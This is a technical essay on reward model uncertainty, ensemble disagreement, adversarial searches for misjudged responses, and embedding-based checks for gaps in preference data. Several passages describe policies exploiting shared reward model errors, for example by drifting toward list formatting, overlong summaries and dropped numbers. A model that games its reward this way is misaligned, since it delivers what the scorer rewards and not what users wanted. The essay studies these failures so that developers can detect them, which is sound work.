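Reward models can disagree a great deal even when they are trained on the same data. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) used a public collection of about 50,000 pairs drawn from eight older datasets. They partly trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with one linear head, froze the model, added nine more heads and trained all ten on the same pairs. They then used the heads to score the preferred responses in four sections of RewardBench. The median variance across the heads was above 3.81 in every section (a standard deviation of almost 2 points). The margins between preferred and rejected responses also varied, so the heads differed by more than a constant. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects real differences in what the heads learned.

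The disagreement may instead reflect training that stopped early. Linear heads trained on the same embeddings and comparisons have essentially the same best-fitting weights, so with enough training they should end up close together. These heads trained for half a pass through the data, or 2,060 steps. At the learning rate used, each weight could move by roughly 0.02 at most. Much of the spread could be left over from the random starting weights, which would cause disagreement on well-covered topics as well as on missing ones. The margins would also vary if the heads ranked every pair the same way but on different scales. A developer can guard against unfinished training by continuing until disagreement on familiar held-out pairs stops falling.

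In reinforcement learning, the same study multiplied the penalty for drifting from the starting policy by the variance of the reward. In the GPT-2 experiment, 29% of 80 ordinary training runs ended with a policy worse than the starting one, compared with 5% of 80 runs that used the variance. If the variance is usually around 4, as it was on the benchmark responses, multiplying by it makes the penalty several times stronger almost everywhere. A uniformly stronger penalty might have prevented as many bad runs, so the result may not show that the variance is informative.

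Vote counts and small margins are poor measures of disagreement because they will falsely flag pairs of responses that are about equally good, where more comparisons would change very little. In the earlier example of the two condolence letters, two models favor each letter and one is undecided. That looks like a deep split, but the standard deviation of the margins is only 0.08. *RewardUQ* notes that some researchers also treat a small margin as a sign of uncertainty in itself.

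Noisy labels can also make models disagree. When raters' choices conflict, a model's score can depend on the order of the conflicting examples in training, so separate runs produce different scores. This disagreement is epistemic in the strict sense, because more data would reduce it. But with more labels the runs would converge on a margin near zero, and the developer would have paid to learn that raters are divided. If the dataset contains the individual ratings, the developer could learn that by reading them.

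### Searching for responses with wrong scores

A developer can deliberately search for disagreement between reward models. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to write responses that one reward model scores above average and a second scores very low. In a controlled version, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the preference labels and served as the measure of true quality. They trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on those labels with different random seeds.

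On ordinary responses, the correlation between uncertainty and true quality was close to zero (−0.05). On the responses that the search found, it was −0.70, so the more uncertain responses were usually worse. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that high uncertainty is a useful sign of low quality, but that uncertainty is little help in judging which of two low-uncertainty responses is better. This suggests that a developer with a ranked list of prompts has reason to pay much attention only to those at the very top.

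The strong correlation may owe more to the second model's accuracy than to disagreement between the models, though. Just before this analysis, the paper redefines uncertainty as the first model's score minus λ times the second model's score, and its experiments used values of λ between 8 and 12. With weights like these, a response counts as uncertain mainly because the second model gave it a low score. When the researchers weighted the two models equally, the share of searches that passed a strict test fell from 93% to 16%. The test required a response that scored above average with the first model but was near the very bottom in true quality. Plain disagreement can also be high when both models score a response highly but one score is much higher than the other.

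The full method found serious errors in leading reward models. Human judges agreed that the response it found was worse than the lower-scored alternative in 100% of cases for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, 83% for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and 79% for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. Some of the responses repeated the prompt, some had gibberish in the middle of a long text, and some had no punctuation. These errors were at least partly due to missing data, because adding about 1,000 such responses to the training set as rejected examples made errors harder to find. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded.

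The errors rarely carried over from one reward model to another, which is expected because the method looks for errors that one model makes and another doesn't. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss a bad response that every reward model overrates. The strange texts it finds, which a policy might exploit, are also a different kind of gap from common user requests that the data don't cover.

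### How an ensemble comes to agree on an error

The classic evidence against relying on agreement comes from *Helping or Herding?* (2023), in which Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues used models that are small by current standards. They pretrained T5 language models five times from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, continuing a helpful conversation, and writing factual news summaries.

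Early results support using disagreement. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. On the conversation task, the largest ones averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But they disagreed about responses that one of them had selected for a high score. In the Reddit and conversation tasks, two models with different pretraining picked different winners from the same 16 responses more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining agreed more often and tended to overestimate the same responses. Varied pretraining also improved selection. When the largest reward models chose among Reddit summaries, those chosen by an ensemble of five models with different pretraining beat the starting policy's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single model.

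The researchers then trained policies against the ensembles. In the conversation task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the data were in list format, but after training, about half of the policy's responses were. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the post. News summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contain an error. All the members of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so combining their scores didn't prevent them.

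This can happen with summary length, for example. In the Reddit data, raters preferred slightly longer summaries. Suppose five reward models learn from those choices that an extra 100 words adds 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 points. The data contain few summaries that are far too long, so the models don't learn where the benefit ends. Policy training then makes the summaries longer, because longer ones score higher. Once a summary is 600 words too long, the models score it between 5.4 and 6.6 points above the original. The average margin has grown from 1 to 6, and the standard deviation has grown in proportion, from 0.07 to 0.42. Every model now predicts that more than 99% of raters would choose the longer summary, so a developer who measures disagreement by predicted probabilities would find almost none.

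Eisenstein and colleagues, citing earlier research, explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for cases near the boundary between one answer and the other, but underestimate it far from the training data, where the members may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They suspect that Monte Carlo dropout has the same fault. The Bayesian linear head wouldn't necessarily do better, since length can be one of the directions in which its uncertainty is lowest.

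Afrin and Shihab put the problem into a formula. Suppose each of J models scores a response with an error c + uⱼ, where c is the same for all the models and uⱼ is particular to model j. If these parts are independent, then

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J.

The shared error c does not appear in the second line. Five models with Var(c) = 1 and Var(u) = 0.1 have a disagreement of 0.08, and the variance of their average's error is 1.02. Five other models with Var(c) = 0 and Var(u) = 1 have ten times the disagreement, 0.8, but their average is far more accurate, with an error variance of 0.2.

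Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can recover c. If long messages were truly one point better than the developer thought, and the models' shared error in favour of long messages were one point smaller, every score would stay the same, so the developer can't tell from the scores which account is true. The developer needs an outside measure of quality, and even that can mislead, because random noise in the measure looks just like an error shared by all the models. They therefore recommend two outside measures with unrelated errors, such as an exact checking program and a separate judge.

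Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and with a PaLM 2 model not trained on those data. The PaLM 2 model detected more cases in which further training made the policy worse.

### More varied ensembles and distance-aware estimators

One reply is that the ensembles of 2023 were too uniform, since their members had the same architecture and learned from the same comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tried a more varied ensemble of Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models. Each model judged a solution, and the reward was the average log-probability they gave to the answer "Yes". The policy's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising.

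So evaluators from different model families don't guarantee safety. But the experiment is only indirect evidence about preference data, because the evaluators were prompted language models rather than trained reward models, and one of them was the policy itself. A rising average also doesn't prove that all four evaluators agreed. Higher scores from just one could have raised it, and in that case a developer who watched the spread of scores might have noticed the disagreement.

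Variety probably removes errors that come from one model's pretraining or architecture, which fits with how rarely Bukharin and colleagues' attacks carried over. But it can't remove errors that come from the comparisons, such as the raters' preference for the 300-word birthday message.

Another option is to measure distance from the training data directly, which Eisenstein and colleagues proposed as future work. Xu and colleagues built a model that does this. With an ordinary linear head, the predicted margin can keep growing as a response becomes more extreme. Their model caps the size of the features and divides the predicted margin by the uncertainty, so a pair far from all the training pairs gets a prediction closer to an even split. In principle, this would flag the summary that is 600 words too long.

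Their experiments don't show that it would, because they compare benchmarks and don't report whether uncertainty rises on the lists and overlong summaries that the 2023 ensembles scored too highly. Distance also can't reveal a bias in the middle of the data. If thousands of the compared responses were 300 words long, the 300-word birthday message may be close to the training data in every respect the model represents, and its high score would then come with low uncertainty.

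### Which weak signals disagreement can find

It makes sense to check prompts with high uncertainty, but not to skip the rest just because their uncertainty is low. How much a developer can learn from the uncertainty depends on why the signal is weak.

| Weak signal | What uncertainty tends to do | Main risk | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing prompts | Rises if the models extrapolate differently | A miss, if they all extrapolate the same way | Searching the data for similar prompts |
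| Missing behaviour | Can rise, but only if someone writes the behaviour and scores it | A miss, because the policy never produces the response | Reading the responses that raters compared |
| Disagreement among raters | Should be low once there are enough labels | A false alarm, from noisy labels or from counting votes | Individual ratings |
| Shared wrong cue | Stays low | A miss | A judgement of quality that doesn't depend on the same raters |

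Five reward models might well disagree about the birthday message as a response to the bereaved user's request. But if the developer scores only what the policy currently writes, the models will compare only refusals and will probably agree.

### Testing an estimator by removing a topic

A team can test how well its own estimator detects missing prompts by removing one topic from a single dataset, which isolates the effect of the topic. None of the experiments described above did this. Xu and colleagues came closest when they compared HelpSteer2 with two benchmarks, but those datasets differ in how their makers built the pairs as well as in subject matter.

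Suppose the preference data contain 2,000 pairs about grief. The check would go like this:

1. Set aside a few hundred labelled grief pairs for testing, and as many pairs on other topics.
2. Train one ensemble on all the remaining data, a second without any grief pairs, and a third without the same number of randomly chosen pairs on other topics. Use the same starting model and the same random seeds for all three.
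3. For each ensemble, measure the standard deviation of the margins on both test sets, and the accuracy.

The third ensemble, trained after random removal, controls for the rise in uncertainty that a smaller dataset can cause on every topic. Suppose the typical standard deviation on the grief pairs is 0.40 with all the data, 0.44 after random removal and 0.80 after the grief pairs are removed, while on other topics it never exceeds 0.46. In that case the estimator has detected the gap. If accuracy on grief falls from 75% to 60% but the standard deviation hardly changes, the estimator has missed the gap. If neither changes, the models learned enough about grief from the other data, and there was no real gap. A rise in uncertainty with no loss of accuracy is a false alarm, at least for the pairs in the test.

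Several things can spoil the result. If the starting model has learned from millions of other preference pairs, some were probably about grief, so deleting 2,000 pairs doesn't remove the topic. A keyword search will also miss some grief pairs, such as one where the user asks for help with a eulogy but never mentions death. A standard deviation from five models is noisy, so the team should repeat the check with perhaps a dozen topics and count how often uncertainty rises most on the removed topic.

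With a Bayesian linear head on frozen embeddings, the check needs no retraining. The matrix H is a sum over the comparisons, so the team can subtract the terms for the grief pairs and recompute the uncertainty. Subtracting terms can never lower the uncertainty of any pair, so a rise on grief is evidence only if it is larger than both the rise on other topics and the rise after removing comparisons at random. This version is fast enough to run on hundreds of topics, but it tests only the head, since the embeddings stay the same.

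The team can adapt the check to other kinds of weak signal. To imitate missing behaviour, it can keep the grief prompts but delete every pair in which a response grants the user's request, then measure uncertainty on responses that grant it. To imitate a wrong cue, it can relabel the grief pairs so that the longer response always wins. Accuracy against the original labels should then fall on pairs where raters had preferred the shorter response. If uncertainty on those pairs stays low, the team has directly measured how badly its estimator misses a shared bias.

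## Comparing training prompts with real prompts in embedding space

Reward models can all extrapolate the same way on a kind of prompt they have never seen, and their agreement then hides the gap in the preference data. A developer can look for such gaps more directly by checking whether the data contain anything like the prompts the model has to handle. A keyword search and some reading are enough to check one request, but for a million requests the developer can compare embeddings. The developer embeds the prompts in the preference data (the training prompts) and a sample of prompts the model should handle (the reference prompts), then looks for reference prompts that have few or no training prompts close to them.

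The comparison needs no responses, ratings or reward model, so it is inexpensive to run. Because it ignores responses, it can find only missing prompts. If the data held a thousand requests for messages in a dead parent's voice, each with two refusals to choose between, the comparison would show good coverage, even though no rater had compared a refusal with a written message.

### Where the reference prompts come from

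Collections of real prompts differ a great deal, so the gaps that appear depend partly on the choice of reference sample. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) compared a million conversations from the free and Pro versions of Anthropic's Claude.ai with two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Coding made up 15 to 25% of conversations in all three, but other uses varied. On Claude.ai, web and mobile app development made up more than 10%, and several categories of writing, research and education made up 6 to 10% each. Many WildChat users wanted prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. LMSYS-Chat-1M had more conversations that tested what a model could or would do, including a large cluster of requests for extreme sexual, hateful and abusive content.

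These figures are from 2024, and usage has surely changed since. But a developer who used WildChat as the reference would probably have found Midjourney prompts near the top of the list of gaps, even if no one asked the developer's own assistant for them.

Preference datasets also differ. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compared three of them, keeping only the 41,787 examples in which users made claims that a model could assess. Community Alignment had relatively more content about morality, relationships and how users saw themselves. HH-RLHF was mostly factual, and Chatbot Arena had the largest share of users rated low in openness. Because of the filter, these proportions don't describe the whole datasets, but they suggest that comparing each dataset with the same reference prompts would reveal different gaps.

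A developer's own traffic is usually the best reference, but it has gaps. People whom the assistant served badly may have stopped asking. Rare requests may also be missing by chance. If a kind of request makes up one in 20,000, there is about a 61% chance that a random sample of 10,000 will contain none. If such a request matters, the developer has to add examples deliberately.

The prompts used for reinforcement learning are another useful reference sample. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that the reward model scores only responses to these prompts during reinforcement learning, so its accuracy on a benchmark with very different prompts can be misleading. A developer can compare the preference data with the reinforcement learning prompts to see where the reward model has to extrapolate during training, and compare both sets with real traffic to see what each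 lacks.

### Distance to the nearest training prompts

The simplest measure comes from image classification. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) scales every embedding to length 1 and computes

r_k(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖,

where z is the embedding of the new item and z₍ₖ₎ is the kth closest embedding in the training data. The test flags the item if this distance is greater than a threshold λ. The usual choice of λ lets about 95% of familiar items pass, so setting it takes no examples of unfamiliar ones.

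For embeddings of length 1, the distance is √(2 − 2c), where c is the cosine similarity. The similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose k is 10 and λ is 0.65. If the tenth-closest training prompt to a question about roast chicken has a similarity of 0.92, the distance is 0.40 and the question passes. If the tenth-closest prompt to the bereaved user's request has a similarity of 0.70, the distance is 0.77 and the test flags the request.

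To set λ, the developer holds out some training prompts, measures their distances to the rest, and takes the 95th percentile. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes a version that uses distances within the training set, where a prompt must not count as its own neighbour because that distance is zero. Duplicates can cause the same problem in held-out preference data, since one prompt can appear in dozens of pairs. If the developer splits the data by pair, most held-out prompts will have an exact copy among the rest, and λ will be far too small. Removing duplicate prompts before splitting avoids this.

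With λ at the 95th percentile, the test should flag about 5% of new prompts that resemble the training prompts, or about 20 in a cluster of 400 reference prompts. If it flags 120 (30%), something about the cluster is unfamiliar, and the developer should read those prompts. But 5% is an average over all topics. People ask for short stories in many different ways, so even familiar story requests may lie far apart, and the test might flag 12% of them. Arithmetic questions are more alike, so it might flag 1%. It is therefore better to compare each cluster's rate with the rate for held-out training prompts in the same cluster, if there are enough of them.

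The value of k sets how many similar training prompts a request needs to count as covered. With k = 1, a single training prompt about writing as a dead relative would cover every similar request, whereas k = 50 would require 50 reasonably close neighbours. One example seldom teaches a reward model anything reliable, so a small k will tend to miss gaps, while a large k may flag narrow topics that a few dozen good comparisons already cover.

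Mahalanobis distance is an alternative that measures how far an embedding lies from the centre of the data:

D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)),

where μ is the average embedding and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the data vary in each direction. A deviation counts for more in a direction where the training prompts hardly vary. (The Bayesian linear head's formula has the same form, but is built from differences between responses.) A single centre suits data with one theme. Preference data mix recipes, code and grief, and their average may not be close to any real prompt, so nearest neighbours are probably the safer choice for finding gaps.

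### Each cluster's share

A developer can also sort both sets of prompts into the same clusters and compare shares:

share ratio = cluster's share of the reference prompts / cluster's share of the training prompts.

A cluster with 4% of the traffic and 0.2% of the training prompts has a ratio of 20. Suppose the developer has 10,000 reference prompts and 50,000 training prompts, and four of the clusters look like this:

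| Cluster | Share of reference prompts | Share of training prompts | Share ratio | Number of training prompts | Flagged by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3% | 4% | 0.75 | 2,000 | 4% |
| Debugging code | 16% | 4% | 4 | 2,000 | 5% |
| Messages in another person's voice | 4% | 0.2% | 20 | 100 | 30% |
| Sheep farming | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 | 50 | 40% |

The ratio and the distance test give different results for debugging and sheep farming. Debugging's share of traffic is four times its share of training prompts, but 2,000 training prompts may be plenty, and nearly all the debugging requests have close neighbours. Sheep farming has a ratio of exactly 1 but few close neighbours. The reward model learns from the comparisons it has, whatever share of the dataset they make up, so a developer should look at the number of training prompts alongside the ratio. The ratio is more useful for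 deciding what to fix first, since it also reflects how often users make the request.

Sampling error is small for large clusters. A share of 4% in a sample of 10,000 has a 95% interval of roughly 3.6 to 4.4%, which puts the ratio between 18 and 22. The sheep farming cluster has only ten reference prompts, so its true ratio could easily be half or double the estimate. If a cluster has no training prompts, its ratio is infinite, so it makes more sense to list such clusters separately and sort them by their share of traffic.

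### A classifier that tells the two sets apart

The third measure does without clusters. The developer takes equally many training and reference prompts and trains a classifier to predict, from an embedding, which set a prompt came from. If p is the predicted probability that it is a reference prompt, then

p/(1 − p) ≈ density of reference prompts at that point / density of training prompts at that point.

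This follows from counting the prompts in a cluster. In equal samples of 10,000, the cluster of messages in another person's voice would have 400 reference prompts and 20 training prompts. A good classifier would give a prompt there a p of 400/420, or 0.952. The odds would be 0.952/0.048, or 20, the same as the share ratio. If the samples differ in size, the developer has to multiply the odds by the number of training prompts divided by the number of reference prompts. With all 50,000 training prompts, the cluster would have 100 of them, so p would be 400/500, or 0.8. The odds would be 4, and multiplying by 5 gives 20.

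A simple classifier can be enough to find gaps in the training prompts. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers trained a single linear layer on a frozen language model's activations to recognise unusual or harmful requests, sampling the two classes equally often. They had only a few examples of harmful requests to train on, whereas a developer looking for gaps can use the whole reference sample.

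The classifier will use any difference between the sets, including ones that don't matter. If contractors wrote the training prompts in full sentences and real users type in lower case, it can separate the sets almost perfectly by style. Nearly every reference prompt then gets a high ratio, even those on topics the training prompts cover well. Reading the highest-scoring prompts usually reveals this problem. The classifier can also memorize the prompts it trained on, which inflates the ratios, so the developer should score each prompt with a classifier that did not train on it. Comparing a classifier's accuracy on its training prompts and on held-out prompts shows whether it has memorized them.

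### What similar embeddings can hide

A general-purpose embedding tends to group prompts by topic and task, but the right response may depend on something else. For example, a user might paste in some text messages and ask for a birthday message in the voice of his mother, who is travelling. Another user might make the same request, except that his mother died in the spring. Most of the text is the same, so the embeddings are probably close together, but the developer wants the model to acknowledge a loss only in the second case.

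This can make a gap seem to disappear. Suppose the developer responds to the share ratio of 20 by adding about 2,000 training prompts that ask for messages in another person's voice, mostly best-man speeches and joke cards from the family dog. The cluster's share of the training data rises to 4% and its ratio falls to 1. The bereaved user's request now has plenty of near neighbours, so the distance test probably doesn't flag it, even though the training data still contain no requests for a message from a dead parent.

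Different people can also want different responses to the same prompt. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus*, apply the nearest-neighbour idea to this problem. They represent what a user wants as a direction, such as a particular weighting of helpfulness and brevity, and count a direction as a gap if it is more than a small distance ε from every direction in training. The training data can therefore cover one user's preferences but not another's even when both type the same prompt, and a measure that compares only prompts would miss this difference.

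Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, found a case of this kind in real data. They trained a small reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of each of two datasets, to compare its accuracy on a pair when the pair was in the training data and when it wasn't. In the Community Alignment data, the models did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these users had joined in a second wave of recruitment. They were as proficient in English as the other users and wrote about the same range of topics, so a map of topics would not have shown a gap.

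The information about stakes or tone may still be in the embedding. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) predicted the average reward of a model's responses from the prompt alone, using a linear model on a general-purpose embedding of 1,024 numbers. This worked even within categories such as coding and general chat, so the embeddings held more information than the category alone. But an ordinary distance weights all 1,024 numbers equally, so a difference in a few of them has little effect on the total. A developer can label a few hundred prompts and train a small classifier to detect a specific feature, such as bereavement. The developer can also embed a one-sentence description of the user's situation instead of the prompt. Both approaches require the developer to suspect beforehand that the distinction matters.

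The number of clusters can also create or remove a gap. With finer clusters, the 400 reference prompts for messages in another person's voice might split into 380 ordinary requests and 20 that involve someone who has died. All 100 of the training prompts might fall in the first cluster, leaving none in the second. With coarser clusters, all 400 reference prompts might end up in a "personal writing" cluster, which could have 15% of the traffic and 12% of the training prompts. That ratio of 1.25 is probably too low to prompt an investigation.

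No setting is correct in general, so a developer can repeat the analysis with two or three embedding models, several values of k and several numbers of clusters, and prioritize the gaps that keep appearing. The developer can also check the results by rewording the prompts. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models adapt to different preferences, measures whether a model ranks responses the same way when the prompt is paraphrased. A coverage measure should also give consistent results across paraphrases. If a request is far from the training prompts in one wording and close to them in another, the difference reflects the embedding more than the data.

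### Whether distance predicts failure

No published study seems to have directly tested whether a reward model makes more errors on prompts that are farther from its training prompts. Xu and colleagues came close, but they measured distance in the reward model's own features, which depend on the responses as well as the prompts. The remaining evidence is indirect and mixed.

Reward models often lose little accuracy on unfamiliar prompts. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested a reward model on English summaries of English posts, then translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy was 72.3% with everything in English, 70.3% with only the posts (the prompts) translated, and 65.7% with only the summaries translated. Even when they replaced the prompts with random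 words, accuracy fell less than they had expected. The study tested one small model on one task, but its results suggest that unfamiliar responses, which a comparison of prompts can't detect, are a bigger problem than unfamiliar prompts.

LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect the translated text from the reward model's scores. Given one translated prompt and one English one, their method picked the translated one 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Their measure was −log(e^r₁ + e^r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two responses. Each prompt's scores include an arbitrary constant that shifts this measure, so a weak result is not surprising. They chose not to measure distance to the training data because developers often don't release it. This is probably one reason the direct test is missing, though it doesn't apply to a developer who owns the data.

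*Generalization Analogies* (2023) makes a stronger case against relying on distance. It tested LLaMA reward models on 69 distribution shifts. The models generalized well across the extreme shifts but often failed on ordinary-looking questions that offered "$100" for a wrong answer. This was partly because they preferred text that resembled their pretraining data, which happened to be the right choice in many of the extreme cases. A reward model may therefore need no new data for a distant prompt, yet still make a serious error on one with many neighbours in the training set.

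Much of a reward model's success depends on the responses. Verhoeven and colleagues used 84 kinds of difference between the two responses, such as length, politeness and compliance, plus details about the users and models, to try to predict how well their reward models would do on unseen pairs. These explained 52% of the variation in performance on one dataset and 38% on the other. The unseen pairs came from the same datasets as the training pairs, so few of their prompts can have been very different from the training prompts. The experiment therefore shows that performance varies a great deal even where coverage is good, but not how much prompt distance would improve the predictions.

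The evidence for using distance is better for responses than for prompts, although it depends heavily on the representation. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to discard information that doesn't help predict preferences. They then measured the Mahalanobis distance from each response written after reinforcement learning to the responses the policy wrote before that training. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 labelled as exploiting the reward model's faults were much further away than normal ones. Straight-line distance and cosine distance did not separate the two groups, and in a standard reward model the outliers were not reliably the bad responses. For prompts, Anthropic's 2022 study used distance from its helpfulness data to detect harmful requests, and a modified Mahalanobis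 distance beat the standard one at every layer and model size tested. But recognising a different kind of request is easier than predicting that the reward model will misjudge the responses to it.

A developer shouldn't assume that responses close to the reward models' training data will have low ensemble disagreement. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained three policies with different limits on how far each could move from its starting point. The more tightly limited the policy, the closer its responses were to the centre of the reward models' training data, and the more the three reward models disagreed about them. This is weak evidence, because three policies would fall in this order by chance one time in six, and parts of the paper describe the same responses as far from the training data.

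The strongest result on failures of the policy itself uses distance to known failures. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave two small models 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, and collected five responses to each. Qwen 2.5 7B gave no unsafe response to 4,923 of the prompts, but 790 of those produced at least one unsafe response when sampled 150 more times. They then ranked the apparently safe prompts by how many of their 20 nearest neighbours had already failed. The top 10% contained 2.31 times as many hidden failures as a random 10% would have for Qwen, and 1.82 times as many for Gemma 3n E4B. Failures therefore cluster in embedding space, so a developer who finds one bad response has reason to test similar prompts. The study did not use the models' training data, so it can't show whether the failing prompts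 were far from it.

Two other results suggest that distance from training data is useful. *DistAL* (2026), a robotics paper, compared several measures of how unfamiliar a robot's camera images were, and distance to the nearest training images predicted failure best. It warns that a robot may have to leave familiar states to recover from a mistake, and that the distances depend on the choice of image encoder. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) trained the same language model on preference data built from either LMSYS prompts or synthetic ones, and tested it on other LMSYS prompts. Training on LMSYS prompts gave higher average rewards and win rates. Matching the prompts probably helped, but the synthetic prompts may also have been worse in other ways.

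There is so little direct evidence for this measure that a developer should test it before spending much money on its results. One test is to sort held-out labelled pairs by how far their prompts are from the training prompts, then compare the reward model's accuracy on the nearest and furthest fifths. Another is to have people review the policy's responses to 100 flagged prompts and 100 unflagged ones, without telling them which are which. If they find 30 bad responses in the flagged group and 10 in the other, distance is useful for finding prompts where this policy fails. If they find 18 and 15, the policy handles the flagged prompts about as well as the rest, even though they are unusual.

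## When the compared responses leave out the wanted behaviour

A developer has to look at the responses to find out whether a behaviour is missing, because comparing prompts can't reveal it. For example, a dataset could contain a thousand requests for messages in a dead parent's voice, all of them answered with refusals.

### How often a pair contains the behaviour

A comparison gives direct evidence about a behaviour only if one response shows it and the other doesn't. Let q be the probability that a single response to a prompt shows the behaviour. If the two responses are independent samples, the first alone shows it with probability q(1 − q), and so does the second alone. Therefore

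P(exactly one of the two shows the behaviour) = 2q(1 − q).

If the wanted behaviour appears in 1% of responses (q = 1%), about 2% of pairs include it, so 1,000 prompts with one pair each give about 20 useful pairs. At Lambert's estimate of $1 to $10 per human preference, each useful pair costs $50 to $500. If q = 0, collecting more comparisons doesn't help.

Showing raters more responses to each prompt helps somewhat. If each response independently has probability q of showing the wanted behaviour, a set of k responses includes at least one that shows it and one that doesn't with probability 1 − q^k − (1 − q)^k.

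| q | Useful pairs per 1,000 prompts | Useful sets of four per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 4 |
| 1% | 20 | 39 |
| 10% | 180 | 344 |
| 50% | 500 | 875 |
| 99% | 20 | 39 |

The last row matters when a developer wants a policy to do something less often. For example, if 99% of the policy's responses open with a compliment, raters will rarely see a response without one.

An average rate can be misleading because q varies between prompts. If the policy always shows the behaviour on 1% of prompts and never on the rest, the average is 1%, but no pair of responses to the same prompt contains one of each kind. Sampling several responses to each prompt is therefore better than sampling one response to each of many prompts.

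To estimate q, the developer needs a judge, either a person or a language model, who can recognise the behaviour. If 300 independent responses contain no examples, q is probably below 1% (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of responses). When the behaviour is rare, the judge's false alarms can greatly inflate the estimate. Suppose that q is 1% and that the judge catches 90% of real examples but also flags 5% of the other responses. Out of 1,000 responses, the judge will flag about 59, of which only 9 are real, so the apparent rate is almost six times the true one. A person should read the flagged responses to remove false alarms, and a sample of the others to see what the judge misses.

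### Sampling from more models

Sampling from several models gives more variety, but only if some of them behave differently. If the developer's policy writes the birthday message 1% of the time and another model writes it 30% of the time, a pair with one response from each is useful about 30% of the time.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the paper that introduced the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) tested whether the compared responses leave out behaviour that some people want. In one example, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a response that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model only offers secular responses, raters can't express a preference for one that draws on faith.

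The researchers surveyed 3,000 adults in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or a wedding toast, and showed each participant 20 of them. Each prompt came with four responses. One was the default response of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the researchers selected the other three to represent the two ends and the middle of a value dimension. For most prompts, the dimension was one of two from research on the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The second runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values. Preferences varied widely within each country, and the results were similar across countries.

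Twenty-one language models then answered the same prompts, and a GPT-4o judge compared each response with the middle one. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of participants had scores at or above the lowest model's score on both dimensions. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the choice of each word more random, did not reliably produce a wider range of values.

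The 41% figure should be read with some caution, because the main analysis left out every choice of the default response. Participants chose the default 61% of the time in the United States and 35% of the time in India, with the other countries in between. The researchers excluded it because it usually resembled one end of the dimension, which gave that end two of the four options, but the models' usual style evidently suits many people. Each participant's score also rests on only a few choices, so some of the variation between participants is due to chance.

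The sets of four responses that the researchers sampled from each model give better evidence of a gap. On average, only 15% of the sets contained at least one traditional response, and 30% contained a survival-oriented one. If a traditional response were equally likely for every prompt, the 15% would imply that about 4% of responses were traditional. The true rate could be lower, because a judge who wrongly labelled 4% of responses as traditional would produce the same 15% even if none were.

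### Asking for different responses

Raters can't choose a response that nobody has written. Demonstrations can supply the missing behaviour, but Zhang, Milli and colleagues offer a cheaper method, negatively correlated (NC) sampling, in which including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. They prompted a single model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values". Although the prompt didn't name any values, the share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented one rose from 30% to 53%.

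Most of this gain must have come from a higher q. With negative correlation, the probability that exactly one of two responses shows the behaviour is

2q(1 − q) − 2c,

where c is the covariance, a measure of how often the two responses show the behaviour together compared with independent samples. Negative correlation makes c negative and so raises the probability. But the most it can do is stop both responses from showing the behaviour at once, which makes the probability 2q. At q = 1%, that is an increase from 1.98% to 2%. For sets of four, even perfect negative correlation could have raised the 15% to only about 22% if q had stayed the same on every prompt. A developer looking for a rare behaviour therefore needs a prompt that makes the behaviour more common, and variety for its own sake is less important.

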